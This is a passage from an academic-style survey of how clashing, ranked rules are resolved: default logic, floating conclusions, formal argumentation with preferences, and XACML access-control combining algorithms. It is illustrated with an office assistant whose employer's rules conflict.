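The method also departs from Reiter by giving weight to an order whose condition doesn't hold, so the Colonel's order affects what O'Reilly should do even while the heating is off. Andersen and Rendsvig defend a similar departure for beliefs. They argue that if you accept the default that a match ignites when struck, you should be able to use it when planning a fire, even while the matches are still in the box. The argument for looking ahead seems at least as strong for commands, since an agent that ignores an order until it applies may discover too late that it could have avoided a conflict.

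### Which answer is right?

Under all three methods, O'Reilly must open the window if he arrives to find the heating already on. The methods differ only on whether he should turn the heating on himself.

In Hansen's most persuasive example, a sign from the Director of a factory says that you must press the red button if a light flashes. The foreman orders you never to press it. A colleague then suggests that you make the light flash by short-circuiting it. If the light did flash, you would have to press the button, because the Director outranks the foreman. But it would be absurd to conclude that you ought to short-circuit the light. Hansen says you ought to do that only if the colleague's request ranks at least as high as the foreman's order, as it might in an emergency.

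This example has the same structure as the order puzzle, but the colleague's request is easy to reject because it is a prank. An office might instead rank R4 (copy the lawyer if a file is to be opened) highest, then a new rule, "if a client writes, do not copy the lawyer", and then R3 (open a file if a client writes). Under Hansen's method, the assistant stops opening files for clients. An employer who thinks of files as the purpose of the office might well prefer Horty's answer, which is to open the file and copy the lawyer. The employer could reply to Hansen that R3's low rank was meant to settle direct clashes with other rules, not to make the whole rule optional. So the right answer may depend on what the ranking is for as well as on the structure of the rules.

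The result also depends on what the Colonel meant. Hansen suggests asking whether O'Reilly would properly carry out the Colonel's order by leaving the heating off, and whether the Colonel would want the heating off if the window is shut. The Colonel wants to avoid being too warm, so both answers could easily be yes. The order would then be a ban on having the heating on with the window shut, and we should write it as an unconditional command. All the methods Hansen compares then reject the Captain's order.

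Horty's simple definition of defeat doesn't single out Hansen's answer. Neither the ban nor the Major's order alone contradicts the Captain's order, so nothing defeats the Captain's order and all three answers remain acceptable. Horty later adopted a more complicated definition, which Andersen and Rendsvig also report, that allows several higher-ranked defaults to jointly defeat a lower one. Under this definition, the ban and the Major's order together defeat the Captain's, and only Hansen's answer remains acceptable.

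Liao and colleagues exclude such questions about meaning from their study because detachment normally uses only the rules that somebody explicitly gave. This division of work is reasonable, but it means whoever writes down the Colonel's order has already settled much of the dispute.

### Where rankings come from

O'Reilly's ranking comes from the ranks of the officers. Lawyers call this criterion *lex superior*, under which a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority. Maranhão and colleagues describe two other criteria. Under *lex posterior*, a more recent rule prevails over an older one, and under *lex specialis*, a more specific rule prevails over a more general one. They regard it as clear that higher authority prevails over both recency and specificity. When recency and specificity conflict with each other, there may be no fixed way to decide.

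In one example, an existing rule lets electricity distributors use the land beside federal roads as far as they need it to install their transmission network. A new statute lets a private company that operates a road under a public concession exploit that land commercially. The rules conflict if we read the first as letting distributors use the land for free and the second as letting the company charge them for it. Ranking the newer rule higher favours the road company, while ranking the more specific rule higher seems to favour the distributors, because their rule covers one kind of user and the statute covers every kind.

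But the road company can also claim specificity, because the statute covers only roads under concession, while the distributors' rule is not limited to them. On a natural definition, one rule is more specific than another if its condition entails the other's, but not the reverse. By this test neither rule is more specific, because not every road under concession has an electricity distributor beside it, and not every distributor uses a road under concession.

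Hansen leaves specificity out of his method. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot gave the example of a code that bans fences but requires a white fence if the owner has a dog. They think that a dog owner should put up a white fence, because the rule about dogs is more specific. Hansen's method doesn't give this result unless somebody ranks that rule above the ban. He doesn't consider this a defect, because specificity isn't always the right criterion, particularly when the rules come from different sources. People who use his method must therefore supply the ranking themselves, and they may disagree about it.

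Authority doesn't rank the office rules, because the same employer issued all four. Specificity doesn't settle the clash between R1 and R2 either, at least by the entailment test, because clients write about things other than contracts, and people other than clients write about contracts. If R2 came a month after R1, recency favours R2, and neither authority nor specificity favours R1.

A small change produces the same problem as in the road case. Suppose that in January the employer says, "If a client writes about a contract, do not reply that day," and in March, "If a client writes, reply that day." If a client now writes about a contract, ranking the rules by recency means replying that day, and ranking them by specificity means waiting. The employer may have meant the March rule to abolish the exception or assumed that the exception still applied.

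## What should be done when the ranking leaves a conflict open?

Suppose the employer never ranked R1 against R2, and a client writes about a contract. Default logic then gives two extensions, one with a same-day reply and one without.

There are two standard ways to draw conclusions from several extensions. A skeptical consequence belongs to every extension, and a credulous consequence belongs to at least one.

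| | Reply that day | Do not reply that day | Open a file | Copy the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extension | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Second extension | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Skeptical consequence | no | no | yes | yes |
| Credulous consequence | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under either policy, the assistant can proceed with the file and the copy. For the reply, skeptical reasoning yields no duty, while credulous reasoning yields two conflicting duties.

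Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, also considers picking one extension arbitrarily and keeping to it. He thinks this is sensible and that people often do it, but it can't define what follows from a set of rules, because two reasoners, or one reasoner on different days, may pick different extensions.

Credulous consequence is an odd policy for forming beliefs. Suppose Nixon is both a Quaker, which is a good reason to think he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a good reason to think he isn't. A credulous reasoner accepts both conclusions, but not their conjunction, because no extension contains it. We could read each conclusion as "there is good reason to believe this", but Horty objects that we would still not know whether to believe that Nixon is a pacifist.

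### Two duties, or one duty to choose

Credulous consequence is less odd for duties, because an employer can order both a reply and no reply. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* develops two deontic logics, one for each of two intuitions about moral conflict. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* matches them roughly to credulous and skeptical reasoning.

On the credulous reading, an act is obligatory if some extension supports it. Both Or and O¬r then hold, but O(r ∧ ¬r) does not, so there is no deontic explosion. The skeptical reading makes an act obligatory only if every extension supports it. Neither Or nor O¬r then holds, which leaves only the disjunctive duty O(r ∨ ¬r). Brink defends such a duty for insoluble conflicts, but here the assistant fulfills it whether or not it does r.

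The readings also differ on what follows if the assistant holds back the reply. On the credulous reading, it has left an order unfulfilled and has something to report to the employer. On the skeptical reading, it has done everything it had to do. The credulous reading therefore seems better for recording what the employer ordered, while the skeptical reading seems fairer for deciding whether to blame the assistant.

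### Floating conclusions

The duty to open a file rests on R3 in both extensions. Other conclusions hold in every extension but for different reasons. Suppose the employer adds two rules: "if you reply to a client that day, enter the letter in the log" and "if you do not reply to a client that day, enter the letter in the log". Both extensions now contain a duty to enter the letter in the log, but it follows from replying in one and from not replying in the other. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called such results floating conclusions.

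A skeptic can treat multiple extensions in two ways. Let Φ be an extension, which is a set of arguments, and let \*Φ be the set of conclusions those arguments support. The skeptic can accept every conclusion that all the extensions share, which gives the intersection of the sets \*Φ. Or the skeptic can accept only the conclusions supported by arguments that all the extensions share, which gives \*(the intersection of the sets Φ). The log entry is accepted under the first method but not the second.

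Most logicians assumed that the first test was right. Horty gives a counterexample in which a man's parents will both certainly die within a month, each leaving half a million dollars. The man wants to buy a yacht and must put down a large deposit now, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million within six weeks. Nobody can check the wills, but his brother, who has never been known to be wrong, writes that their father will leave his money to the brother and their mother will leave hers to the man. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother will leave her money to the sister and their father will leave his to the man.

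The man inherits half a million in both extensions, but Horty thinks he may reasonably refuse to count on getting it. One of the letters must be wrong, so perhaps both are, and the father's money is going to the brother and the mother's to the sister. Most people Horty presented the case to shared his suspicion, although he did no formal survey.

He adds a test for anyone unconvinced. Suppose the man had heard only from his brother. He could then reasonably believe that he would inherit, as he could on any other very reliable testimony. If the sister's letter ought to make him less confident, then a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument, even though both siblings predict that he will get the money.

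Accepting a floating conclusion resembles the valid classical argument that if B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. The resemblance depends on assuming that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why someone who refuses to choose between them must assume that.

### Replies to Horty

One objection is to how Horty formalizes the letters. If we split each letter into two claims, and let the man believe any claim that his other beliefs don't rule out, we get four extensions. The man inherits nothing in one of them, so his inheritance is no longer a floating conclusion. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because we adjust the premises to get the answer we want. His complaint has some merit, but it is also a weakness that the logic's results can depend on whether somebody made one statement or two, and this affects employers who merge their rules.

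Another objection is that the example depends on the size of the deposit, since many people would pay it if it were one dollar. Horty finds this intriguing but points out that a logic would then have to grade conclusions by how well the premises support them, instead of sorting them into those that follow and those that don't.

Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees that some floating conclusions are unacceptable but attributes this to missing premises. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, we shouldn't conclude that the suspect killed the victim. Prakken would add a rule that a contradiction between two witnesses is a reason not to rely on either. Neither testimony then supports anything, so it no longer follows that the suspect killed the victim.

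Prakken would still accept floating conclusions where the conflict doesn't damage the evidence. For example, Brygt Rykkje has a Norwegian name but was born in the Netherlands. Whether he is Norwegian or Dutch, he probably likes ice skating, and the conflict casts no doubt on the statistics about either nation. Similarly, if a judge finds two conflicting interpretations of a legal norm, and the defendant has committed a tort under both, Prakken sees no reason for the judge to choose between them.

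Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, object that hidden premises don't explain why we think something is missing in some cases and not in others. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions so far: a conflict that discredits the sources, as with the witnesses, and a plausible compromise from which the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, so they may well live between the two, in Washington. Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, which leaves no plausible compromise, so she presumably lives in one city or the other.

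This proposal fits all ten of their examples, but they chose the exceptions to fit those examples. They also got their verdicts by informally asking people, mostly academics. More usefully, they observe that both exceptions depend on the possibility that both conflicting claims are false.

That possibility doesn't arise for the log entry, because the assistant will either reply that day or not, and one of the two new rules will apply either way. It can therefore safely plan to make the entry. It should be more careful if one colleague reports that the employer wants a hotel in Paris and not in Rome, and another reports the reverse. Both reports suggest that the employer needs a flight, but both colleagues may have misunderstood, and the employer may be staying at home.

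An authority can also settle an open conflict by decree. Schuster and colleagues describe a man caught with stolen jewellery who must have either stolen it or bought it knowing it was stolen. By their account, a German court can convict him of whichever offence carries the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which one he committed.

Rejecting floating conclusions in the wrong way creates another problem. An earlier system of Horty's discards two equally strong arguments as soon as they conflict. Prakken objects that this can let through a conclusion that should remain in doubt. In his example, Dixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he isn't. He lives in Chicago, where people usually own guns, but by a stronger rule pacifists don't. Once the system discards the argument that Dixon is a pacifist, nothing opposes the conclusion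 that he owns a gun, although he may well be a pacifist. Makinson and Schlechta called arguments like the discarded one, which are neither accepted nor safe to ignore, "zombies".

The same mistake could happen in the office. Suppose the employer adds "if you do not reply to a client that day, do not open a file" and ranks it above R3. An assistant that discarded both R1 and R2 would open a file, although one of the two extensions forbids it. An assistant that kept only the arguments shared by both extensions would avoid the mistake and still reject floating conclusions.

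### Constrained output

Makinson and van der Torre get a similar choice between policies without using defaults. Their method in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) leaves out as few rules as it can when the full set produces unacceptable obligations:

1. Find the sets of rules whose output is acceptable and to which you can't add another of the rules without making it unacceptable.
2. Work out the obligations that each of these sets produces.
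3. Either join the results, which is the credulous policy, or intersect them, which is the skeptical one.

With the original four office rules, the sets are {R1, R3, R4} and {R2, R3, R4}. If rules can chain, both sets produce duties to open a file and copy the lawyer. The union of their results also includes a duty to reply and a duty not to reply, but doesn't combine them into a contradiction. The intersection leaves out those two duties.

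Constrained output can disagree with default logic, as it does on Corporal O'Reilly's orders when their ranking is removed. He is told to turn the heating on in winter, keep the window shut in winter, and open the window if the heating is on. Reiter's logic gives two extensions, and the heating is on in both because nothing directly contradicts that order. Constrained output also allows O'Reilly to drop the heating order, since he can then obey the other two. A skeptic must therefore turn the heating on under Reiter's logic, but under constrained output has only a duty to turn the heating on or keep the window shut.

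### Rules about broken rules

Makinson and van der Torre required the output to be consistent with the facts as well as with itself. They needed this for contrary-to-duty rules, which prescribe what to do once somebody has broken another rule. Chisholm's example, in which a man ought to help his neighbours and fails to go, contains such a rule. Let g stand for "he goes" and t for "he tells them he is coming":

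1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

In standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 give Ot, while lines 3 and 4 give O¬t, which contradicts axiom D. Putting both conditionals in the same form doesn't help, because one of them then follows from another line. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because g entails ¬g → ¬t. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first half is true. Yet the four English sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

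Specifying times can remove the difficulty in some versions, such as one where a robbery comes before its punishment. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore also give Prakken and Sergot's version, in which time plays no part. Its norms are that there ought to be no dog, that if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign, and that if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. In this example, there is a dog.

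Here the obligations must be consistent with the facts as well as with each other. If they only have to be consistent with each other, any two of the three rules can be used together, and one pair produces duties to have no dog and no sign. The skeptical policy would then give a duty to have no dog or put up a sign. If the obligations must also be consistent with the fact that there is a dog, the ban on dogs has to be left out. The other two rules then produce a duty to put up a sign, and the skeptical and credulous policies agree. In Chisholm's case the same method gives a duty not to tell the neighbours.

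This suits someone who can no longer change the facts and must, in a phrase of Bengt Hansson's that Pigozzi and van der Torre quote, "make the best out of the sad circumstances". Applying it too early would be a mistake. Suppose an employer adds to R1 "if you have not replied that day, apologize the next morning". At noon the assistant hasn't replied but still can, so it shouldn't treat the failure as fixed and start drafting the apology. The output also omits the broken duty, so an assistant that has to report its failures must compare what it did with the original rules.

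Contrary-to-duty rules therefore differ from an unresolved conflict like the one between R1 and R2. Chisholm's man could have obeyed every rule by going, but the assistant can't obey both R1 and R2 when a client writes about a contract.

### What each policy costs

A skeptical assistant has no duty either way about the reply, but it will still either send it or not. If the assistant does nothing whenever it finds no duty, it will obey R2 and break R1 every time, just as if the employer had ranked R2 higher. When two orders both require action, as Ada's obligations do, doing nothing breaks both. Schuster and colleagues warn that leaving floating conclusions unsettled can likewise cause an "alarming inability to derive norms of action".

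A credulous assistant knows about both duties but not which to fulfil. It has to choose a whole extension, because picking duties one at a time from the combined list could produce a combination that neither extension allows. For example, with the added rule against opening a file when there is no same-day reply, the list includes both holding back the reply and opening a file.

Choosing arbitrarily between the conflicting commands at least gets the work done. Doyle (1982) describes jumping to conclusions as pervasive in artificial intelligence when action requires a decision but solid knowledge is lacking. But arbitrary choices are unpredictable, so one client might get an answer on Tuesday while another waits until Wednesday for no reason the employer could explain. An assistant that always made the same choice would avoid this, but it would in effect add a ranking that the employer never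 gave.

The assistant can ask the employer instead of guessing. Prakken similarly says that a judge who hears two conflicting witnesses would question them further before drawing a conclusion, for example by asking whether they heard any sound. The extensions differ only on the reply, so comparing them shows the assistant what to ask. Asking takes the employer's time, and it helps only if the answer arrives before the day ends. If no answer comes, the assistant can consider which mistake would be easier to correct. It can still send the reply late, on Wednesday, but it can't take the reply back once the client has read it.

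## Can the ranking of rules itself be disputed and changed?

When the assistant asks about one letter, the employer may answer with a general instruction, such as "later rules prevail", which will settle future conflicts too. But if the employer has also said that rules about contracts prevail, the two instructions about priority can conflict just as R1 and R2 do. Formal argumentation handles both kinds of conflict in the same way.

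### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung introduced the basic model in 1995. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which, and it can be drawn as dots joined by arrows. It does not represent what the arguments are about. On Tuesday, when a client writes about a contract, the assistant has an argument A for replying that day (from R1), an argument B for not replying (from R2) and an argument F for opening a file (from R3). A and B attack each other, and nothing attacks F.

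A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains a counterattack against every attacker. The set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends them all. It is complete if it also contains every argument that it defends. Dung used these ideas to define several kinds of acceptable set:

- The grounded set is the smallest complete set. To find it, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add the arguments they defend, and repeat until nothing new appears.
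- A preferred set is a complete set that isn't part of any larger complete set.
- A stable set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it.

On Tuesday the grounded set is {F}. There are two preferred sets, {A, F} and {B, F}, and both are stable.

If we add three arguments X, Y and Z that are unrelated to the others, where X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, no stable set exists. Stable sets then give no guidance even about the file. Hansen's example had the same problem, since a conflict over a scarf affected the duty to write to an aunt. The grounded set and both preferred sets still contain F.

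### From rules to arguments

ASPIC+ is a framework for building arguments out of rules. It distinguishes strict rules, which hold without exception, from defeasible rules, which are presumed to hold but can have exceptions. An argument starts from premises and applies rules one after another, and each step is itself a smaller argument. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), Modgil and Prakken stress that ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself, so its users must still choose a language, a set of rules and a way of comparing arguments.

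You can attack the argument for a same-day reply in three ways. You can undermine it by disputing a premise, for example by arguing that the sender isn't a client. You can rebut it by arguing for the opposite conclusion, as B does. Or you can undercut it by arguing that R1 doesn't apply, perhaps because the client's message is an automatic holiday notice. Undercutting removes the reason to reply without giving a reason not to.

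A successful attack is called a defeat. A rebuttal normally succeeds unless the attacking argument ranks below the one it attacks. An undercutter succeeds whatever its rank. Modgil and Prakken explain in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* that if rank could block an undercutter, a weak undercutter and its stronger target could end up in the same acceptable set. The assistant would then apply R1 while accepting that R1 doesn't apply.

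If the employer hasn't ranked R1 and R2, neither argument ranks below the other, so A and B defeat each other. If R2 ranks above R1, only B's attack succeeds, and the grounded set becomes {B, F}.

### Comparing chains of rules

An argument that chains several rules needs its own rank. The last-link principle gives it the rank of its final rule, while the weakest-link principle gives it the rank of its lowest-ranked rule.

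In the office version of the order puzzle, R4 (copy the lawyer if a file is to be opened) ranks highest, followed by "if a client writes, do not copy the lawyer", and then R3 (open a file if a client writes). The argument for copying the lawyer uses R3 and then R4. Under the last-link principle, it is as strong as R4 and defeats the argument against copying. Under the weakest-link principle, it is only as strong as R3 and is defeated. The assistant opens a file in both cases.

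Liao and colleagues match weakest link with Greedy and show that last link reproduces Reduction, the method of guessing the final obligations and then checking the guess. When Reduction has no answer, the corresponding argumentation framework has no stable set.

Hansen's Optimization is harder to reproduce. In the office example, Optimization drops R3, so the assistant doesn't open a file. But no rule forbids opening a file, so nothing attacks the argument for opening one. Liao and colleagues therefore add defeats. When an argument defeats a chain, it also defeats the part of the chain that ends with the weakest rule. The argument against copying the lawyer then defeats the argument for opening the file, although their conclusions are compatible. With these additions, weakest link gives Hansen's results.

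All three results assume that the ranking compares every pair of rules and has no ties. Suppose two low-ranked rules, tied with each other, require the assistant to book a meeting room and to arrange a call. Two high-ranked rules, also tied, forbid the call if the room is to be booked and forbid booking the room if the call is to be arranged. Greedy gives two answers, one in which the assistant only books the room and one in which it only arranges the call. Weakest link adds a third, in which the assistant does both and breaks both high-ranked rules. Each prohibition depends on a low-ranked rule, so it is too weak to defeat the argument for booking or calling.

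*Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) covers default logic with rankings that leave some pairs of rules uncompared. Such rankings are more realistic than complete ones, because employers rarely rank every pair of rules.

Choosing between the link principles also requires considering which logical requirements a system should meet. Closure requires that if you accept some conclusions, you also accept whatever follows from them by strict rules. Other requirements are that accepted conclusions don't contradict each other, directly or through what follows from them, and that a conflict doesn't disturb unrelated conclusions. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) reports a counterexample to closure in one earlier system that used last link. It also reports finding no ASPIC-style system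 that meets all five standard requirements under preferred sets while allowing preferences, undercutters and unrestricted rebuttals, and it sets out to provide one.

### Priorities that follow from rules

So far the ranking has come from outside the system. According to *On Structured Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (2019), Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's 1997 work was arguably the first to use priorities between defeasible rules to rank arguments. They also let the priorities themselves be conclusions of defeasible rules, by giving each rule a name that can appear in other rules. "Later rules prevail" then becomes an ordinary defeasible rule: if rule x is later than rule y, then x ranks above y.

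A proof can take the form of a debate between a proponent and an opponent. An argument is justified if the proponent can leave the opponent with no further move, however the opponent attacks. Either side may also challenge the priority of one rule over another in the same debate.

Sanjay Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) extends Dung's framework for the same purpose. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate the idea with a dispute about the weather. One person argues that London will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN. This claim is a reason why the CNN argument shouldn't defeat the BBC argument, rather than evidence about the weather, so in the extended framework it attacks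 the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument.

The second person replies that CNN is more accurate, according to statistics. The two claims about reliability express opposite preferences, so they attack each other. The second person then argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct, which cancels the attack on the claim about CNN. That claim survives, and so does the forecast of rain.

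Whether one argument defeats another now depends on which preferences you accept. Relative to a set S, X defeats Y if X attacks Y and no member of S attacks that attack. Defence is also harder, because a counterattack works only if members of S defeat every preference argument that would cancel it.

### The office dispute before and after the employer decides

Suppose R2 dates from January and R1 from March, and the employer has given two priority rules:

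- P1: a later rule prevails over an earlier one.
- P2: a rule about contracts prevails over other rules.

When a client writes about a contract, P1 favours R1 and P2 favours R2. The assistant can construct these arguments:

| Argument | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A, from R1 | Reply that day | B |
| B, from R2 | Do not reply that day | A |
| F, from R3 | Open a file | nothing |
| D, from P1 and the dates | R1 ranks above R2 | T, and B's attack on A |
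| T, from P2 and the topic | R2 ranks above R1 | D, and A's attack on B |

A attacks B in return, but T would cancel that attack, so A needs D to defend it against T. Similarly, B needs T. The preferred sets are {A, D, F} and {B, T, F}, and the grounded set is {F}. The assistant should open a file but has no settled answer about the reply. It can ask the employer whether date or topic should determine the ranking, which is more useful than asking about this letter alone.

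Suppose the employer answers, "When date and topic disagree, go by topic." This adds an argument M, which attacks D's attack on T. We can compute the new grounded set in three steps:

1. Nothing attacks M or F, so both belong to it.
2. M cancels D's attack on T, so T belongs to it.
3. T cancels A's attack on B, so B belongs to it.

The result is {M, F, T, B}, which is also the only preferred set and the only stable one. The assistant should open a file and not reply that day. If the employer had chosen date, the same steps would have produced a duty to reply. R1, R2, P1 and P2 all remain, and P1 can still settle clashes between two rules unrelated to contracts.

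The employer should also say whether P1 applies to the priority rules themselves. Suppose it does, and P1 is more recent than P2. The assistant could then use P1 to argue that P1 ranks above P2, even if the employer hasn't ranked them. Unless P2 counts as a rule about contracts, nothing opposes this argument, so P1 prevails. That seems too easy, since the dispute was about whether dates should matter.

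Comparing longer chains of rules may require several preferences. In Modgil and Prakken's example, one argument uses r1 then r2, and its rival uses r3 then r4. The first is stronger by weakest link if r3 ranks below both r1 and r2. One argument might show that r1 ranks above r3 and another that r2 does, but neither is enough alone. Modgil and Prakken therefore let a group of preference arguments jointly attack an attack. They also arrange preferences in levels, so that an argument can cancel only an attack on the level immediately below it. In the office example, A, B and F are on the bottom level, D and T are above them, and M is on top. Modgil and Prakken show that the conclusions in any complete set of such a framework are consistent.

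Modgil and Bench-Capon handle these attacks on attacks within Dung's theory by translating a framework with levels into one of his. They replace each attack of A on B with a chain in which A attacks "A is not acceptable", which attacks "A defeats B", which attacks B. A preference argument can then attack "A defeats B" in the ordinary way. They prove that the same original arguments belong to every preferred set, and the same ones to at least one, before and after the translation.

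### Changing the ranking to get a particular result

In the office dispute, the employer chose a priority rule and the assistant worked out the consequences. An employer might instead start with the result they want and look for a ranking that produces it. Guido Governatori and his co-authors study this problem in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012), using a logic in which a superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. They revise only that relation, keeping all the facts and rules, and argue that this is a natural form of legal reasoning. For example, a judge who can't rewrite two statutes may still decide which prevails.

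Deciding whether a suitable ranking of the rules exists is NP-complete in general. You can check a proposed ranking quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a suitable one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If 20 separate pairs of rules clash, and you can rank each pair either way or leave it unranked, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. You can't always settle the pairs one at a time, because the conclusion of one rule may trigger another. This hardly matters for a small office, but it could for a large code of regulations.

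Changing the ranking of rules can't always produce the desired result. When a client asks about parking, R1 requires a same-day reply and no rule opposes it, so the employer can't remove that duty by changing priorities. Re-ranking also can't create a duty to phone the client if no rule requires a call. Governatori and his co-authors analyse when changing the ranking alone can succeed, and identify where the superiority relation contributes to a conclusion.

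A broad priority rule can also have consequences the employer didn't intend. Ranking R2 above R1 affects only the clash between those two rules, while P2 affects every clash between a contract rule and another rule, including rules the employer hasn't written yet. If the employer later says not to open files for contract enquiries, P2 will rank that rule above R3 too.

### When the ranking is incomplete

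Sometimes the assistant can act without knowing the ranking. In an example from Modgil and Bench-Capon, argument X promotes life, and arguments Y and Z promote property. Y attacks X, Z attacks Y, and X attacks Z. An attack fails if its target promotes a more important value than the attacker does.

Argument X is acceptable whether life or property matters more. If life matters more, Y's attack on X fails and X defeats Z, so the acceptable arguments are X and Y. If property matters more, X's attack on Z fails and Z defeats Y, so the acceptable arguments are X and Z.

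In the dialogue game that Modgil and Bench-Capon describe, someone defending argument X may first claim that life matters more than property. The opponent has to answer that property matters more, and so concedes the ranking that protects Z from X. The defender can then withdraw the first claim and use Z against Y. The defender never has to commit to either ranking, whereas earlier games required a commitment even when X was acceptable under both.

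However, considering every possible ranking soon becomes impractical. Modgil and Bench-Capon note that if each complete ordering of the values is represented by its own argument, the number of arguments is the factorial of the number of values. Ten values would require 3,628,800 arguments.

Recent work on incomplete information bears on changing preferences, but doesn't yet fully explain how they change. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) represents uncertainty by a set of completions, each filling in the missing information in one way. It suggests treating revision and other changes as operations on such sets, but leaves this for future research. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers incomplete preferences. It also drops the usual assumption that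 the preference relation is a partial preorder, so preferences needn't be transitive. That could suit an employer who ranks rules one pair at a time without checking that the rankings are consistent with each other.

In the office example, one completion ranks R1 above R2 and another ranks R2 above R1. The employer's answer eliminates one. If all the remaining completions lead to the same action, the assistant doesn't need to ask. The 2025 paper mentions work by Odekerken, Lehtonen, Wallner and others on two related problems for missing premises. Stability is whether further information could still change a verdict, and relevance is what information could help settle it. An assistant with an incomplete ranking needs to answer the same two questions before it interrupts the employer.

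## How do access-control and network policies combine clashing rules?

Suppose the employer installs software that must allow or block each mail the assistant tries to send. Skeptical and credulous reasoning can both leave that decision open, so computer policies use a combining algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns the results of several rules into one decision. The software decides only whether the assistant may send the mail, not whether the assistant ought to, which is a narrower question than the ones deontic logic deals with.

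### Four possible decisions

XACML is a widely used language for such policies, maintained by the standards organization OASIS. In the current version, which OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) sets out, an enforcement point intercepts each request and passes it to a decision point. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns one of four decisions:

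- *Permit*.
- *Deny*.
- *NotApplicable*: no policy covers the request.
- *Indeterminate*: the decision point can't decide, for example because information is missing.

Every rule has a fixed effect, either Permit or Deny. A rule returns its effect if its conditions hold and NotApplicable if they don't. A rule that denies mail to outsiders therefore returns NotApplicable, not Permit, for mail to a colleague.

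The enforcement point must still act when the decision is NotApplicable or Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point blocks the request unless the decision is Permit, and a permit-biased one allows it unless the decision is Deny. OASIS warns against treating NotApplicable as permission in open systems, because the same web address can often be written in several ways and a ban that matches only one spelling would let the others through.

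### One mail and three rules

Suppose the employer has given the software two rules and later adds a third:

- M1: permit mail.
- M2: deny mail to anyone outside the firm.
- M3: permit mail to the lawyer.

The lawyer works outside the firm, and the assistant wants to send her a mail. All three rules apply, and the answer depends on which XACML algorithm combines them:

- *Deny-overrides* returns Deny if any rule does.
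- *Permit-overrides* returns Permit if any rule does.
- *First-applicable* goes down the list and returns the effect of the first rule that applies.
- *Only-one-applicable* combines whole policies, which are sets of rules, and not single rules. If exactly one policy applies, it returns that policy's decision. If several apply, it returns Indeterminate.
- *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule does, and otherwise Deny.
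- *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule does, and otherwise Permit.

The table shows the decision on the mail to the lawyer before and after the employer adds M3. For only-one-applicable, each rule is in its own policy.

| Algorithm | M1 and M2 | With M3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, order M1, M2, M3 | Permit | Permit |
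| First-applicable, order M2, M1, M3 | Deny | Deny |
| First-applicable, order M3, M2, M1 | Deny | Permit |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Deny |

Adding M3 changes nothing under deny-overrides, because M2 still returns Deny. It also changes nothing under permit-overrides, but only because M1 already permitted every mail, so M2 never had any effect.

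The employer presumably wants the assistant to write to the lawyer but not to other outsiders. In the table, only the order M3, M2, M1 achieves this. XACML also allows policies inside other policies, so the employer can instead put M1 and M2 in one policy under deny-overrides, put M3 in a second, and combine the two under permit-overrides. The first policy returns Deny for every outsider, including the lawyer. The second returns Permit for the lawyer, which overrides the Deny, but doesn't apply to other outsiders, so the software blocks mail to them. Either way, whoever adds "you may write to the lawyer" has to know which algorithm is in use and where to put the new rule.

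### When the software can't check a rule

Suppose the directory of the firm's addresses is offline, so the software can't tell whether the recipient is an outsider. M2 returns Indeterminate, and XACML 3.0 records that it could have returned Deny but not Permit. Under deny-overrides, M1's Permit and M2's possible Deny give Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the mail. Under permit-unless-deny, the mail goes out because no rule returned Deny. Permit-unless-deny guarantees a definite answer, but it doesn't enforce a ban that the software can't check.

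Li, Wang and colleagues (2009) showed in *Access Control Policy Combining* that the previous version, XACML 2.0, could deny a request that no rule denied. In their example, deny-overrides combines two policies. One contains a deny rule that doesn't apply and a permit rule that causes an error. The other permits the request. The faulty rule could only have permitted the request, but XACML 2.0 denies it because that version treated every error as a Deny when it combined policies under deny-overrides.

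Li and colleagues propose treating an error as uncertainty about whether the rule applies. The software works out the decision once as if the rule applies and once as if it doesn't, and ignores the error if the two results agree. In the example, both results are Permit. XACML 3.0 also gives Permit, because it records that the faulty rule could not have denied the request.

### Firewalls and the order of rules

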